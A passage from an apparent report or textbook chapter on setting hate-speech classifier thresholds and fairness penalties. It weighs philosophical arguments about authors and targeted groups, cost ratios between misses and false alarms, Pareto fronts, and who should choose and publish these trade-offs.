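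Suppose recall is 60% for posts about islanders and 80% for posts about mainlanders, and false-alarm rates are 16% for islander authors and 10% for mainlander authors. The squared gaps are 0.04 and 0.0036. With equal λs, the recall gap counts about 11 times as much as the false-alarm gap, only because false-alarm rates are smaller numbers. A team that considers the two gaps equally serious would need to make λ_A about 11 times as large as λ_S. Very large values of both would reward a classifier that gives every post the same score, because all its gaps would be zero.

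The weights π affect all three terms through q, which determines how far a post counts as abuse the classifier missed or as an acceptable post it wrongly flagged. Ines's joke has q = 0.5 if islanders and mainlanders are weighted equally, and q = 0.1 if islanders have weight 0.1. In the second case, flagging the joke counts almost entirely as a false alarm against an islander. Changing π therefore means retraining, which SAJ-MTL avoids. A team could instead keep SAJ-MTL's separate estimates for each annotator group, apply π afterwards and check the two gaps each time it changes the weights. However, no penalty would then hold the gaps down.

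The terms can use different data. L and the recall penalty could use the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, and the false-alarm penalty could use a separate set of posts by authors whose groups are known. But those posts also need labels from the annotator groups that π weights, or q is undefined, and the two sets should be similar in style, or the classifier may treat them differently. It would be cleaner to ask volunteers to contribute their own posts and state their groups, then have in-group and out-group annotators label the posts. The classifier would need the authors' groups only during training and audits.

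## Arguments over whose interests come first

Training cannot supply λ_S, λ_A or the weights π(a,t) in a joint objective like the one above, so people have to choose them, along with the threshold. Most of the available reasons for choosing one value over another come from an older debate among philosophers and lawyers over whether states should punish hate speech. A platform can remove posts but cannot imprison anyone, so an argument that works against a law may fail against a moderation rule.

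### Subjects first

The best-known argument for putting subjects first comes from the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, in *Dignity and Defamation*, the 2009 lectures that grew into the book *The Harm in Hate Speech* (2012). Waldron is concerned with people's standing in society more than with their hurt feelings. In a decent society, he argues, people can leave home without wondering whether a shop or school will turn them away, because everybody takes it for granted that others accept them as equals. He calls this assurance and treats it as a public good like street lighting, though it depends on millions of ordinary people rather than a utility company, and mostly on what they refrain from doing. A poster against a group takes away some of its members' assurance, even if the police would still protect them, and shows other bigots that they are not alone.

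Waldron thinks a few incidents can do disproportionate damage, since people rely on assurance without thinking about it. If so, recall is a poor measure of how well a platform protects subjects, because it gives a missed post that 50,000 people saw the same weight as one nobody opened.

The argument applies to almost everything online. Waldron worries most about expression that lasts, such as print and signs, and a reviewer of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews concludes that his rationale would exempt only spoken words that nobody has recorded and uploaded. But the argument covers far less than "toxicity" does, because it concerns denials that a group's members are equal citizens. People may still say that they despise bankers or politicians. The argument covers "Islanders should not be allowed to vote here". It probably doesn't cover Ines's joke, although Mara and Teo might answer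 that employers who repeat the line are explaining why they would rather not hire islanders.

A simpler reason for favouring subjects is that they did not choose to take part. Authors decide whether to post and what to say, whereas a person demeaned by a post may not even use the platform. This is a reason to count a miss as worse than a false alarm. It is strongest for private people and weaker for politicians, who entered public debate knowing that others would attack them. It is also limited because an author whose acceptable post is removed chose to speak but did nothing to deserve the removal.

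*Hate Speech, Dignity and Self-Respect* makes two objections to Waldron. The first is that citizens' standing has many sources besides what other people say about them, such as laws. The second is that if dignity is part of the reason for protecting free speech, Waldron has to weigh the dignity of the people who attack against that of the people they attack. On laws, Waldron answers that no state has enough police to escort every member of a minority into every shop, so laws against discrimination work only if ordinary people apply them to themselves. On the second objection, he admits that restrictions make expression less free, but notes that racists can still say what they like on countless other subjects. This reply depends on how much each side loses, so he is still weighing one side against the other.

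### Vague rules and unpopular speakers

Even if the aim is right, a rule may not achieve it. Nadine Strossen, a former president of the American Civil Liberties Union, argued to a US Senate committee that hate speech rules are inevitably too vague because their key terms call for subjective judgement (*Written testimony of Nadine Strossen*, 2017). She pointed out that people have accused Black Lives Matter activists of hate speech against the police, and have also called criticism of the movement hate speech. The University of Michigan's lawyer once answered "Very carefully" when a federal judge asked how to tell the speech that the university's code punished from speech that was merely offensive.

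Whoever enforces a vague rule must decide what it means, and Strossen argues that the burden then falls on speakers who are unpopular or lack power where it is enforced. She quotes former Harvard president Derek Bok on Southern universities that kept civil rights activists from speaking because they might be "disruptive" or "offensive". She would still punish speech that directly causes serious and imminent harm, such as genuine threats, targeted harassment and incitement to immediate violence. For everything else, she recommends counterspeech.

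Waldron would restrict speech only on questions that a society has settled, such as racial equality, so an ongoing argument about policing would not be restricted. He also argues that majorities passed hate speech laws out of concern for minorities, and that democracies have mostly administered these laws responsibly. Strossen draws the opposite conclusion from the enforcement records of largely the same countries, so a designer can't cite either of them as having settled the matter.

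Moderation offers better evidence because an auditor can count errors, and some of that evidence favours Strossen. Classifiers wrongly flag counterspeech, the remedy she prefers, and minorities' own speech, even when nobody involved is hostile. However, they also miss a good deal of veiled hate, and a platform that took her advice would deliberately leave most of it up. The comparison with a statute also isn't entirely fair, because a platform can revise its rule and test the new wording within days.

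### The speaker's autonomy

C. Edwin Baker, an American law professor, objected to hate speech rules even where they are clear and officials enforce them evenly. In *Autonomy and Free Speech*, Baker (2011) distinguished two kinds of autonomy. Substantive autonomy is a person's capacity to lead a life they endorse, which depends on money, health and much else. Formal autonomy is a person's authority over their own actions and words, as long as this leaves others the same authority. He argued that governments should promote substantive autonomy, but only by means that respect formal autonomy.

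In one of Baker's examples, Alice convinces Carol that Carol's spouse, Betty, is worthless, and Carol leaves Betty. Betty is miserable, but Carol made the decision and could have rejected what Alice told her. Speech usually does harm in this way, by influencing someone who is free to disagree. Baker gives no protection to threats and manipulative lies because they undermine the other person's ability to decide.

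A designer who agreed with Baker would let respect for authors limit what the platform may do, however much subjects would gain, rather than weigh misses against false alarms. The classifier would flag only threats, manipulative lies and similar cases. Ines's joke would stay up whatever Mara and Teo thought of it, and so would a sincere post arguing that islanders are inferior.

Waldron replies that people also reveal their values through their actions, and governments restrict actions that do enough harm. Exempting words therefore assumes that they cannot do comparable damage, a factual claim that an appeal to autonomy can't prove. Baker's argument is also hard to apply to moderation because he was asking what a state may do to people it expects to obey its laws. A platform that removes a post takes away an audience but leaves the author free to publish elsewhere, though that freedom matters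 less if a few companies carry most public conversation.

### Authors first

A less absolute argument than Baker's can also be made for authors. A platform that removes a post acts against a particular person and owes that person a reason, whereas a platform that misses an abusive post has failed to stop a wrong done by someone else. On this view, a false alarm is like punishing an innocent person, and a miss is like failing to catch a guilty one. American free speech law treats error similarly. Douek (2021), in *Governing Online Speech*, quotes the constitutional scholar John Hart Ely's summary of its approach, "that false-positives are not to be tolerated".

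Counts of false alarms may also understate the harm. People who are unsure whether a platform will accept a post may not write it, which lawyers call a chilling effect. Most automatic moderation happens at upload, so, as Douek notes, it works like censorship before publication. Readers never see the blocked post, so they cannot complain that it is missing.

Waldron sets out and answers Ronald Dworkin's political argument for tolerating even hateful authors. Dworkin held that a majority may impose a law against discrimination only if its opponents had a fair chance to speak against it, however hateful their speech. Suppressing that speech beforehand would spoil the justification for enforcing the law. Waldron finds this hard to take literally, because Britain bans both discrimination and stirring up racial hatred, and its ban on discrimination does not seem to have lost its authority. He thinks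 the loss of legitimacy is a matter of degree and, with proper safeguards, tiny. For a platform, Dworkin's point is at least a reason to be more cautious about removing political arguments than personal insults.

Another argument is that false alarms add to dialect speakers' existing disadvantage. Islanders whose harmless posts are removed because of their spelling have often been misread by teachers and employers too, so the error harms them more than it would a mainlander. This concern favours particular authors and points towards a larger λ_A, whereas treating removal as a punishment favours every author, bigots included, and points towards a higher threshold. The two can conflict, because a higher threshold for everybody can worsen dialect speakers' relative risk.

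The main problem with putting authors first is that abuse silences people too. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, Strossen recalls that the first anti-Semitic slur aimed at her left her "stunned into silence", although she was a well-educated young adult. She later became a leading defender of free speech, but others may stop posting. In the 1990 Canadian case *R. v. Keegstra*, Chief Justice Brian Dickson wrote that hate propaganda may lead its targets to avoid outsiders or try to blend in with the majority.

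The earlier two-threshold example shows how this could reverse the argument. Moving from the low threshold to the high one spared members of group G 76 false alarms, but left up 45 more abusive posts about G. If each of those 45 posts led members of G to hold back two acceptable posts, they would lose 90 posts to save 76. The break-even point is about 1.7 posts held back for each abusive post. A platform would struggle to measure this, because nobody can count the posts people decided not to write, and an audit of false alarms would miss them.

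Baker could answer that people who stop posting after reading abuse choose to do so, while an author whose post the platform removes has no choice. This is hard to accept when the abuse was meant to drive those people away. The platform also plays a part in what they read if it ranks posts and recommends some to readers.

### Letting the affected group judge

The arguments for subjects and for authors do not settle who decides whether a post is abusive. Gupta and colleagues give two possible reasons to favour one group's judgement: its members may understand the matter better or have more at stake in the outcome.

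The claim about understanding draws on standpoint theory, which feminist philosophers such as Nancy Hartsock and Sandra Harding developed from the 1980s. They argued that people in a subordinate position can often understand a social arrangement better than those who benefit from it. A cleaner has to learn a household's habits and expectations, while the family can get by without knowing anything about the cleaner's life. Mara and Teo likewise know how employers use the line about lateness because employers have used it on them, while Paul has never needed to find out.

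In 2022, Sina Fazelpour and Maria De-Arteaga, who later worked on SAJ-MTL, applied such ideas to machine learning. They argued that "diversity" covers several concepts with different reasons behind them, some about knowledge and some about politics, and that a project should choose its measure of diversity accordingly. A team that recruits islanders so that its annotators resemble the public can check by counting them, but a team that recruits them because they notice things others miss has to check whether their labels identify those things. As Gupta and colleagues describe the argument, an annotator's identity matters in relation to the content, so being an islander gives Mara no special authority over posts about farmers.

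The people who best understand a post are not always those with the most at stake. A mainlander who taught on the island for twenty years may understand the joke better than an islander who left with their family at age two, but the islander has more to lose if employers believe it. Authors have a stake too, since Ines loses something if the post comes down. Anyone who gives all the weight to the subject's group because its members bear the consequences has to explain why the author, who also bears consequences, gets none.

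Disagreement within a group is a more practical problem. Suppose that 60 of every 100 islanders, mostly those who work on the mainland, find the joke demeaning, and the other 40 tell it themselves. If islanders have all the weight, the combined probability is 0.6 and the platform flags the post. The 40 then have their own jokes removed under a policy meant to protect them. Giving islanders all the weight stops the majority from outvoting them, but it lets most islanders outvote the rest. A team could send posts that divide islanders to a human reviewer, who would still have to choose between the two camps.

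Belonging to a group also does not guarantee expertise, and standpoint theorists largely agree. Harding and, later, the philosopher Alison Wylie stressed that people achieve a standpoint by reflecting on their situation, often with others, and do not acquire one by birth. The group an annotator selects on a form is therefore only a rough sign of what the annotator knows. Another option that Gupta and colleagues list for π is to weight annotators by their proficiency at the task. A project could test whether annotators know what a coded phrase means, or whether a sentence in dialect is friendly. But such a test needs an answer key, and somebody has to decide who writes it.

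Relying on islanders' judgement can also mean that they read most of the abuse. But their views can still have all the weight on posts they haven't read, if a model estimates their judgements. As with jury learning, those estimates may then be based on very few people.

### One group, one vote or one person, one vote

A designer who distrusts claims to special knowledge can treat all annotators alike. One option, which Gupta and colleagues call "pluralistic", is to give each group the same weight. The other is to weight groups by their share of the population, so that each person counts once. Both have democratic appeal, because the rules bind everyone on the platform and no engineer has to judge which groups are wiser. Companies that have no mandate to decide what counts as abuse might find it easier to defend following their users' judgments.

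Equal weight per group has a technical flaw because the result depends on how the groups are defined. Take the earlier estimates for a post about islanders, 0.7 for islanders and 0.4 for mainlanders. With two groups, the combined probability is 0.55 and the platform flags the post. If the engineers divide mainlanders into northerners, southerners and westerners, each with the same 0.4 estimate, islanders' weight falls from a half to a quarter, the combined probability falls to 0.475 and the post stays up.

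Weighting groups by population share avoids this, since splitting a group also splits its share, but it gives small groups little influence. With a tenth of the weight, islanders could not get the post removed even if all of them called it abusive, because 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.4 is only 0.46. The designer must also decide which population to use, since a group that makes up a tenth of its country may be one in ten thousand of a global platform's users.

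Defenders of equal votes can reply that a majority can rule without deciding every case. It could vote once, on a policy that gives islanders most of the weight on posts about islanders. This has some precedent, since Waldron observes that majorities in many democracies have chosen to protect minorities from hate speech. The voters would have to be a representative sample of users, though, and paid annotators seldom are.

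### Judging the system by its errors

The legal scholar Evelyn Douek argues that designers should stop looking for the right answer on each post. Douek describes an older approach, "posts-as-trumps", in which an author's right to a post overrides other interests. Large platforms can't work like this, because at their scale any rule will block some acceptable posts and allow some harmful ones. When Facebook banned advertisements for medical masks in 2020, its software blocked volunteers who were sewing masks for hospitals while scammers' advertisements kept running. Under Douek's approach, the company would decide how many volunteers it was willing to block to stop most of the scams.

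Douek combines proportionality and probability. Proportionality means that the more severe a limit on speech is, the stronger the justification it needs, and that a platform should use the mildest measure that works. A label or reduced reach may be enough where removal would be excessive. Probability means accepting that errors will happen and choosing which kind to prefer. A designer would then worry less about whether the platform wronged Ines once than about whether it wrongs islanders more often than other people.

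Douek acknowledges that companies might use "errors are inevitable" as an excuse. Douek's example is Facebook, whose chief executive called its failure to remove a militia's page before a protest in Kenosha, Wisconsin, an "operational mistake". Users had reported an event on the page 455 times, which was 66% of all the event reports Facebook received that day. That share suggests a failure of the system rather than bad luck. Douek therefore wants platforms to disclose their error rates, and regards accepting error as the start of a discussion about which rates are tolerable. Douek (2022), in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, urged lawmakers to concentrate on decisions that platforms make upstream of individual cases.

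A good average is little comfort to Ines, however. A believer in individual rights would say that rights forbid planning to wrong some people for the sake of others. Douek answers that every legal system does this when it sets a burden of proof, and that courts have merely been less open about it. This description of courts is persuasive, but courts at least hear each case before they decide it.

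Proportionality also requires a designer to balance interests without fixing how much each one counts, and Douek concedes that platforms have neither the mandate nor any special competence to decide that. The approach also depends on someone being able to recognise an error, which was easy in the case of the blocked volunteers but is not easy with Ines's joke.

### Where the disagreements lie

Some of these disputes are about whether missing an abusive post and wrongly flagging an acceptable one can be compared at all. Justice Antonin Scalia once likened balancing of this kind to asking whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy. Douek thinks the problem is overstated and unavoidable, and the two-threshold example partly supports this view. The low threshold caught 105 more abusive posts and wrongly flagged 334 more acceptable ones. A team that counts harms by the post and chooses the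 low threshold is therefore treating a miss as at least 3.2 times as bad as a false alarm, even if it never states that ratio. Baker would not have accepted that such a ratio justifies anything. A team that shares his doubts can avoid naming a ratio by first capping the false-alarm rate and then catching as much abuse as the cap allows, though it must still choose the cap.

Other arguments depend on whether calling a post "abusive" is a matter of fact or only of opinion. For Waldron, people can be wrong about Ines's joke, because whether it denies islanders' equal standing is a separate question from whether it upset anyone. Standpoint theory also requires a fact, since islanders cannot know best if there is nothing to know. If there is only opinion, the only basis for giving islanders' judgments extra weight is what they have at stake, and an "error rate" measures disagreement with whichever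 annotators the platform chose. A pluralist concludes from this that the platform should take a vote, while Strossen considers the concept too subjective to enforce.

Of these disputes, research could narrow the factual ones. Baker (2008), in *Hate Speech*, accepted that his argument would not persuade him if failing to ban hate speech contributed substantially to serious ethnic violence or genocide. He doubted that such evidence would appear, and thought bans were more likely to make violence worse. Waldron does not rest his case on hate speech laws reducing discrimination, so proof that they fail to do so would trouble him less than one might expect. It would hurt his case more if a platform halved the amount of abuse of a group that it missed in some randomly chosen communities, and the group's members there felt no safer and posted no more often. The same experiment could test whether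 abuse silences people.

An audit that found equal false-alarm rates for every group of authors would weaken Strossen's claim about who suffers under these rules, but not her principle that governments should never punish a viewpoint. A fair test of standpoint theory would show islanders and mainlanders coded phrases with documented origins and compare how many each group recognised. Even if islanders recognised far more, that might not persuade someone who favours equal votes, since few people think doctors should have extra votes on health policy.

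## Choosing a trade-off and setting the model to it

Whichever of these arguments a team accepts, it still has to choose a threshold. It can do this by deciding how much worse a miss is than a false alarm and whose losses to compare, then looking for the threshold that does best by those criteria.

### What a miss would have to cost

Suppose a false alarm counts as one unit of harm and a miss as r units. In the earlier 10,000-post example, moving to the low threshold then reduces total harm only if r is above 334 ÷ 105, or about 3.18.

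Members of group G get 45 more catches and 76 more false alarms, so they gain if r is above 1.69. Everybody else gets 60 more catches and 258 more false alarms, and gains only if r is above 4.3. At r = 2, G gains 14 units and everybody else loses 138, a net loss of 124. Even a team that is sure a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm still has to decide whether G's gain justifies a larger loss to others.

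One way to estimate r is to ask users. *How do you feel?* (Lammerts, Lippmann and colleagues, 2023) showed 160 social media users a fictional platform's decisions about 40 tweets and asked how strongly they agreed or disagreed with each decision. Half could give any number, where twice the number meant twice as strong a reaction. After rescaling, their average rating was −28.1 for a miss and −16.7 for a false alarm, which gives an r of 1.7, almost exactly G's break-even point. The other half used a fixed 100-step scale, which gave an r of 1.2.

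Lammerts and colleagues conclude that users would rather put up with hate speech than see an innocent person punished, although these two figures point the other way. The ratings of correct decisions support their conclusion better. Participants gave +18.2 for catching hate and +36.3 for leaving an acceptable post alone, so turning a miss into a catch improves the rating by 46.2 points, while turning a correct decision to leave a post up into a false alarm worsens it by 53.0. Using these differences, r is 0.87, and the high threshold is better for G and for everybody else. The value of r depends on whether a platform deserves credit for correct decisions, and Lammerts and colleagues themselves think penalising errors matters more. The participants rated the tweets as onlookers, and a person whom the abuse described might have put r much higher.

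### Three rules for comparing the settings

Suppose G has 1,000 members, there are 9,000 other people, and each person wrote one of the 10,000 posts. A group's loss is r times the number of abusive posts about it that the model misses, plus the number of false alarms on its members' posts. Three common rules use these losses differently.

- Least total cost adds up everybody's costs and picks the setting with the smallest sum.
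- Best outcome for the worst-off group looks at the cost per person in whichever group fares worst under each setting, and picks the setting where that cost is lowest. Economists call this Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls.
- Smallest gap picks the setting with the smallest difference in cost per person between the groups. This is an egalitarian rule.

In the table, each cell gives the cost at the high threshold and then at the low one.

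| r | Per 1,000 members of G | Per 1,000 other people | Gap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128, 159 | 23, 45 | 105, 114 | 334, 563 |
| 1.5 | 173, 182 | 30, 48 | 143, 133 | 439, 616 |
| 2 | 218, 204 | 36, 52 | 182, 152 | 544, 668 |
| 4 | 398, 294 | 63, 65 | 335, 229 | 964, 878 |

Under all three rules, the high threshold is best at r = 1 and the low one at r = 4. At r = 2, the high threshold is best under least total cost, and the low one is best under the other two rules. G is the worse-off group at both thresholds, so the result of the worst-off rule switches from the high threshold to the low one at G's break-even point.

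At r = 1.5 the low threshold is worse for both G and everyone else. The smallest-gap rule still selects it, because the others lose more than G does. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) uses the term *levelling down* for equality that comes partly from making better-served groups worse off. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, also found cases in which constraints meant to increase fairness left some subgroups significantly worse off. A team that cares about gaps can guard against this by first discarding any setting that is worse for every group than another available setting, then comparing gaps among the rest.

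### From a cost to a threshold

If the classifier's scores are calibrated, meaning that 30% of the posts scored 0.3 really are abusive, r translates directly into a threshold. Leaving up a post with score p costs p × r on average, and flagging it costs 1 − p. Flagging is cheaper when p is above

threshold = 1 ÷ (1 + r)

An r of 3.18 gives a threshold of 0.24, and an r of 2 gives 0.33. The formula can also be used to find the r that a threshold implies. A platform that chose 0.5 has treated the two errors as equally bad, and one that chose 0.7 has treated a false alarm as 2.3 times as bad as a miss, whether or not anyone there considered the trade-off.

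*First-See-Then-Design* (Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues, 2026) also counts the value of correct decisions when setting the threshold. (Kavya Gupta led this work, and Soumyajit Gupta led the work on the toxicity models described earlier.) The threshold is then the value of leaving an acceptable post alone plus the harm of a false alarm, divided by the sum of the values of both correct decisions and the harms of both errors. With the survey figures from Lammerts and colleagues, the threshold is 53.0 ÷ 99.2, or 0.53. Counting only errors gives 0.37. Ines's joke scored 0.62, so it would be flagged at either threshold if that score were calibrated.

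Raw scores are seldom calibrated, and the models that Lammerts and colleagues tested made mistakes with high confidence even after recalibration. A team can avoid relying on calibration by labelling a sample of posts, counting both kinds of error at each threshold and choosing the threshold whose errors do the least total harm.

A third option is to send a post to a human moderator, and survey participants rated waiting for one at −4.8. If only errors count, a post should then be left up when p is below 0.17, flagged automatically when p is above 0.71, and sent to a moderator in between. In tests by Lammerts and colleagues with three older models, the best setting sent 20% to 32% of posts to moderators when the posts resembled the training data, and at least 98% when they came from another dataset.

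*HateDay* (2024) estimates, for tweets from a single day, that people would have to read at least 10% of all tweets to catch more than 80% of the hate with the best public models. No platform could staff that. Reading 1% would catch only 20% to 40% in most languages and countries. In practice the number of moderators often determines how much abuse stays up, and a team should work out which r its staffing implies. To account for how many people see each missed post, the team could use a measure from the simulation in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, which estimates how much early engagement with hateful tweets a review team would prevent.

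### The Pareto front

Besides the threshold, developers can adjust training settings, such as the penalties in the joint objective described earlier. Trying different combinations produces many models, most of which can be ruled out. Suppose model A is 89% accurate with a gap of 6 points between groups, B is 88% accurate with a gap of 3, C is 87% accurate with a gap of 4, and D is 87% accurate with no gap. C can be ruled out because B is more accurate and has a smaller gap. A, B and D form the Pareto front, the set of models that can't be improved on one measure without getting worse on the other.

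Gupta, Kovatchev and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Pareto trade-offs in fair and accurate detection of toxic speech*, trained a single system to produce the whole front. Their fairness term is the two-group version of the GAP loss that Soumyajit Gupta and others later used for detecting subjects:

GAP = (E₁ − E₀)²

E₁ and E₀ are the classifier's errors on the two groups, weighted in the same way as the subject detector's. Training then minimises

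α × E + (1 − α) × GAP

where E is the error on all posts and α runs from 1 (accuracy only) to 0 (fairness only). Ordinarily a team would train a new model for every α it wanted to inspect. Here a second network, called a hypernetwork, learns to output the classifier's weights for any given α. One BERT model took about 100 minutes to train, so five settings would take 500. With the hypernetwork, the five took about 260 minutes, because each extra setting added only 20.

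Gupta, Kovatchev and colleagues tested fairness to authors and to subjects separately. For authors, they used 24,783 tweets, sorted by dialect with Blodgett's tool. For subjects, they used comments about women or men from Civil Comments. They tried three network designs (two older ones and BERT) and three fairness terms. CLA is meant to equalise miss rates, and ADV, the adversarial method of Xia, Field and Tsvetkov, is meant to reduce false alarms. The table shows BERT's accuracy in per cent.

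| Fairness term | White-aligned tweets | African American English tweets | Gap | Comments about women | Comments about men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4 | 84.5 | 5.9 | 86.4 | 82.5 | 3.9 |
| GAP | 87.4 | 87.3 | 0.1 | 84.5 | 84.2 | 0.3 |
| CLA | 87.8 | 86.9 | 0.9 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 1.8 |
| ADV | 86.9 | 84.5 | 2.4 | 84.2 | 82.9 | 1.3 |

With GAP, about half of the improvement on tweets came from serving the worse-off group better. With ADV, accuracy on African American English stayed at 84.5%, and the gap shrank only because accuracy on the other tweets fell by 3.5 points.

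Even the GAP result may not help authors. The tweets come from the smaller collection that Sap and colleagues studied, in which annotators had called nearly all the African American English tweets toxic (8,725 of 9,027 by this count). If the test tweets had the same mix, false alarms can account for at most about 3 points of the 15.5% error in the first row. The other errors are tweets that annotators called toxic and the classifier left up, which did their authors no harm. Accuracy for the group may rise to 87.3% because the classifier makes fewer false alarms or because it flags more tweets. The paper doesn't give the error rates needed to tell which.

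The front itself, with the GAP term, looks like this.

| α | Gap, tweets | Accuracy | F1 | Gap, comments | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9 | 88.9 | 0.71 | 3.9 | 84.7 | 0.65 |
| 0.75 | 4.2 | 88.5 | 0.70 | 3.3 | 84.6 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 88.1 | 0.69 | 2.6 | 84.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.25 | 1.2 | 87.7 | 0.67 | 1.5 | 84.5 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 87.3 | 0.66 | 0.3 | 84.4 | 0.58 |

Closing the gap on the comments lowers accuracy by only 0.3 points, but it lowers F1 from 0.65 to 0.58. The classifier has become worse at finding toxic comments, which barely changes accuracy because only about one comment in seven is toxic. A Pareto front shows only the objectives plotted on it, so a team choosing a trade-off on behalf of subjects should include recall.

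The last row is also puzzling, because with α = 0 the formula has no accuracy term, and a model that was equally bad for both groups would satisfy it. The figures match those from a separate experiment that kept an accuracy term, so the model at α = 0 probably had one as well.

GAP's lead over CLA is also smaller than a comparison at equal α suggests. On the tweets, CLA's settings fall on nearly the same curve of gap against accuracy as GAP's, and GAP's advantage is that it reaches further along that curve. ADV is clearly worse than both. No experiment trained one model to be fair to both authors and subjects. That would need a front with at least three objectives, which Gupta, Kovatchev and colleagues say their method supports.

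### Good predictions and good outcomes

Whether the team faces a trade-off between the two thresholds can depend on which measures it uses. The high threshold is 96.7% accurate and has a recall gap of 20 points between subject groups, while the low one is 94.4% accurate and has a gap of 10. Both are on the Pareto front for these measures, so the team has to trade accuracy against the recall gap. If it uses total cost and the cost to the worst-off group instead, the trade-off often disappears. The low threshold is better on both at r = 4, and the high threshold is better on both at r = 1.5.

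*First-See-Then-Design* finds the same kind of mismatch in lending. Its example uses German credit records and three parties: a bank that wants profit, applicants who want loans they can repay, and a "social planner" who compares how well different groups of applicants fare. Kavya Gupta and colleagues first found the lending rules with the best combinations of accuracy and equal opportunity, then calculated the bank's profit and the applicants' welfare under each. These rules produced only a small share of the combinations of profit and welfare that the bank could have reached by optimising for those two directly, and often poor ones.

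How much profit the bank gave up for fairness also depended heavily on the rule. With separate lending criteria for each group, the bank could make the worst-off group as well off as possible and keep about 98% of its maximum profit. Eliminating the welfare gap between groups left it with less than 75%. Someone who had committed to closing the gap before seeing these figures would have chosen a much more expensive policy, perhaps without wanting to. Stakeholders should therefore see the available trade-offs before they design the policy, which is the point of the paper's title.

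The same order of work applies to moderation, as does the advice to count consequences, but with two changes. First, a group's welfare has to include its members as both authors and subjects, as G's cost does above. A loan decision mainly affects one applicant, whereas a flag can help a subject and hurt an author, both of whom may belong to G. Second, it is better to send borderline posts to a reviewer than to flag them at random. Kavya Gupta and colleagues show that approving borderline applicants at random can widen the choice of trade-offs, especially for closing gaps. But a platform that flagged borderline posts at random would treat identical posts differently, and an abuser could keep reposting until one got through.

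The front also has to stay accurate on new data. The study scores each set of options from 0 to 1 by how much room it leaves between profit and equality. On hospital records, policies that applied one rule to all patients scored 0.97 on the data used to choose them but 0.16 on other patients. A moderation team should therefore choose its settings on one sample of posts and publish results from another.

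### Who should choose

The platform's own staff understand what a setting does and can change it within minutes, but they also answer for costs and advertising. Volunteer moderators are closer to the people affected. In *Needling Through the Threads* (2025), moderators tried a tool that marks toxic comments in long discussions, and they moved its threshold back and forth until the results fitted their community's habits. Few people could have named the right threshold in advance, but the moderators could find it because they saw the effect on real comments.

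Wikipedia goes further by letting each language community decide whether to use Automoderator, a program that undoes edits that are probably vandalism, and set its threshold. In the interview *Chris Albon*, Albon, whose colleagues at the Wikimedia Foundation built the tool, recalls that the Turkish edition uses about 0.985. If the program's scores are calibrated, the community is treating undoing a good edit as about 66 times as bad as leaving vandalism for a person to find. This is reasonable when volunteers will probably find the vandalism soon. Wikimedia Phabricator's *How will communities configure Automoderator?*, a planning page for the tool, also lists a "log-only" mode among the options that communities were expected to need, so that they could watch what the program would do before letting it act. However, established editors choose the settings, and the people whose edits are undone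 are probably often newcomers with no say.

Asking affected people directly is hard because their answers depend on the question. Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026), in *I think this is fair*, spent nearly two hours with each of 30 people without AI training, and analysed the responses of the 26 who judged a credit-scoring model by its outcomes. Participants chose which traits the model should treat fairly, a fairness measure for each, and how much unfairness they would tolerate. Nobody picked demographic parity, one of the measures experts use most, and twenty used different measures for different traits. Their tolerances were strict, averaging 3.2% for equalized odds between foreign and other workers, while experts commonly accept 10% or 20%. However, the question did not mention any loss of accuracy, so participants did not have to give anything up to be strict.

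Yokota and Nakao (2025), in *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models*, asked 837 American crowdworkers to pick the better of two hypothetical job-matching models, 20 times each, and inferred from the choices how much each person cared about seven measures. About 89% fell into two clusters with no clear preference on fairness. Of the rest, 41 people favoured equal opportunity and 22 favoured similar success rates for Black and white applicants. Twenty choices are few for estimating seven overlapping preferences, and the sample was 89% white. Even so, a platform that averaged such answers would hide the preferences of the people who cared most about fairness, and Yokota and Nakao warn against averaging.

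The same could happen to r. Suppose 90 members of a 100-person panel put r at 2 and the other ten, all members of G, put it at 10. The average is 2.8, which is below 3.18, so the platform keeps the high threshold. If the two groups' averages count equally, r is 6 and the platform moves to the low threshold. Choosing how to combine the answers is therefore another choice of π.

A panel that seeks consensus may also gradually lose minority views. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) examined a system in which users rate content and the platform judges raters by how well they agree with the eventual outcome. Over time, minority contributors' ratings moved towards the majority's. A platform that wants to know what islanders think should collect their answers separately and not reward anyone for agreeing.

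Elected bodies have the mandate that companies lack. But a government that sets the threshold for removing lawful posts controls how much of its critics' speech is removed, which is the danger Strossen describes. It is safer for the government to require platforms to publish their error rates and consult the people affected. The published rates have to cover both wrongful removals and harmful posts left up. Under a European Union code of conduct that Lammerts and colleagues mention, large platforms report yearly on their progress against hate speech. If such reports counted only removals, a company could improve its record by lowering the threshold, and more authors would have acceptable posts removed.

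In a workable division, legislators would set those requirements and the platform would run the system. Separate panels of authors and subjects would compare a few settings from the front. Each setting should come with counts, such as "45 more abusive posts about your group caught, 76 more of your group's acceptable posts removed", because few people have a view on α. Ten of the 26 people in the study by Luo and colleagues changed their priorities after working with the measures, which is a good reason to let panels examine the settings before they vote. The platform would make the final choice and would have to explain any departure from the panels' preferences.

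### What to publish about the choice

- The number of misses and false alarms for each group of subjects and authors, at the chosen setting and at the main alternatives the team rejected.
- The cost ratio r that the choice implies, and whether it gives credit for correct decisions.
- The rule for comparing settings (total cost, worst-off group or gap), and any group that is worse off than under the previous setting.
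- The annotators whose labels define an error, and the weights π given to each group.
- The sample behind the figures, with its date, size and languages, and confirmation that the team did not also use it to choose the setting.
- The people who made the decision, those whom they consulted, how they combined conflicting answers, and the date of the next review.

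## Letting authors and subjects challenge a decision

At any setting, the platform will remove some acceptable posts and leave some abuse up. Publishing the error counts doesn't correct these mistakes, so the people affected need a way to contest the decision. A challenge can also supply facts the classifier didn't have. If the platform removes the joke about islanders, Ines can write back, "I'm an islander." If the joke stays up, Mara can report it and explain that employers say the same thing.

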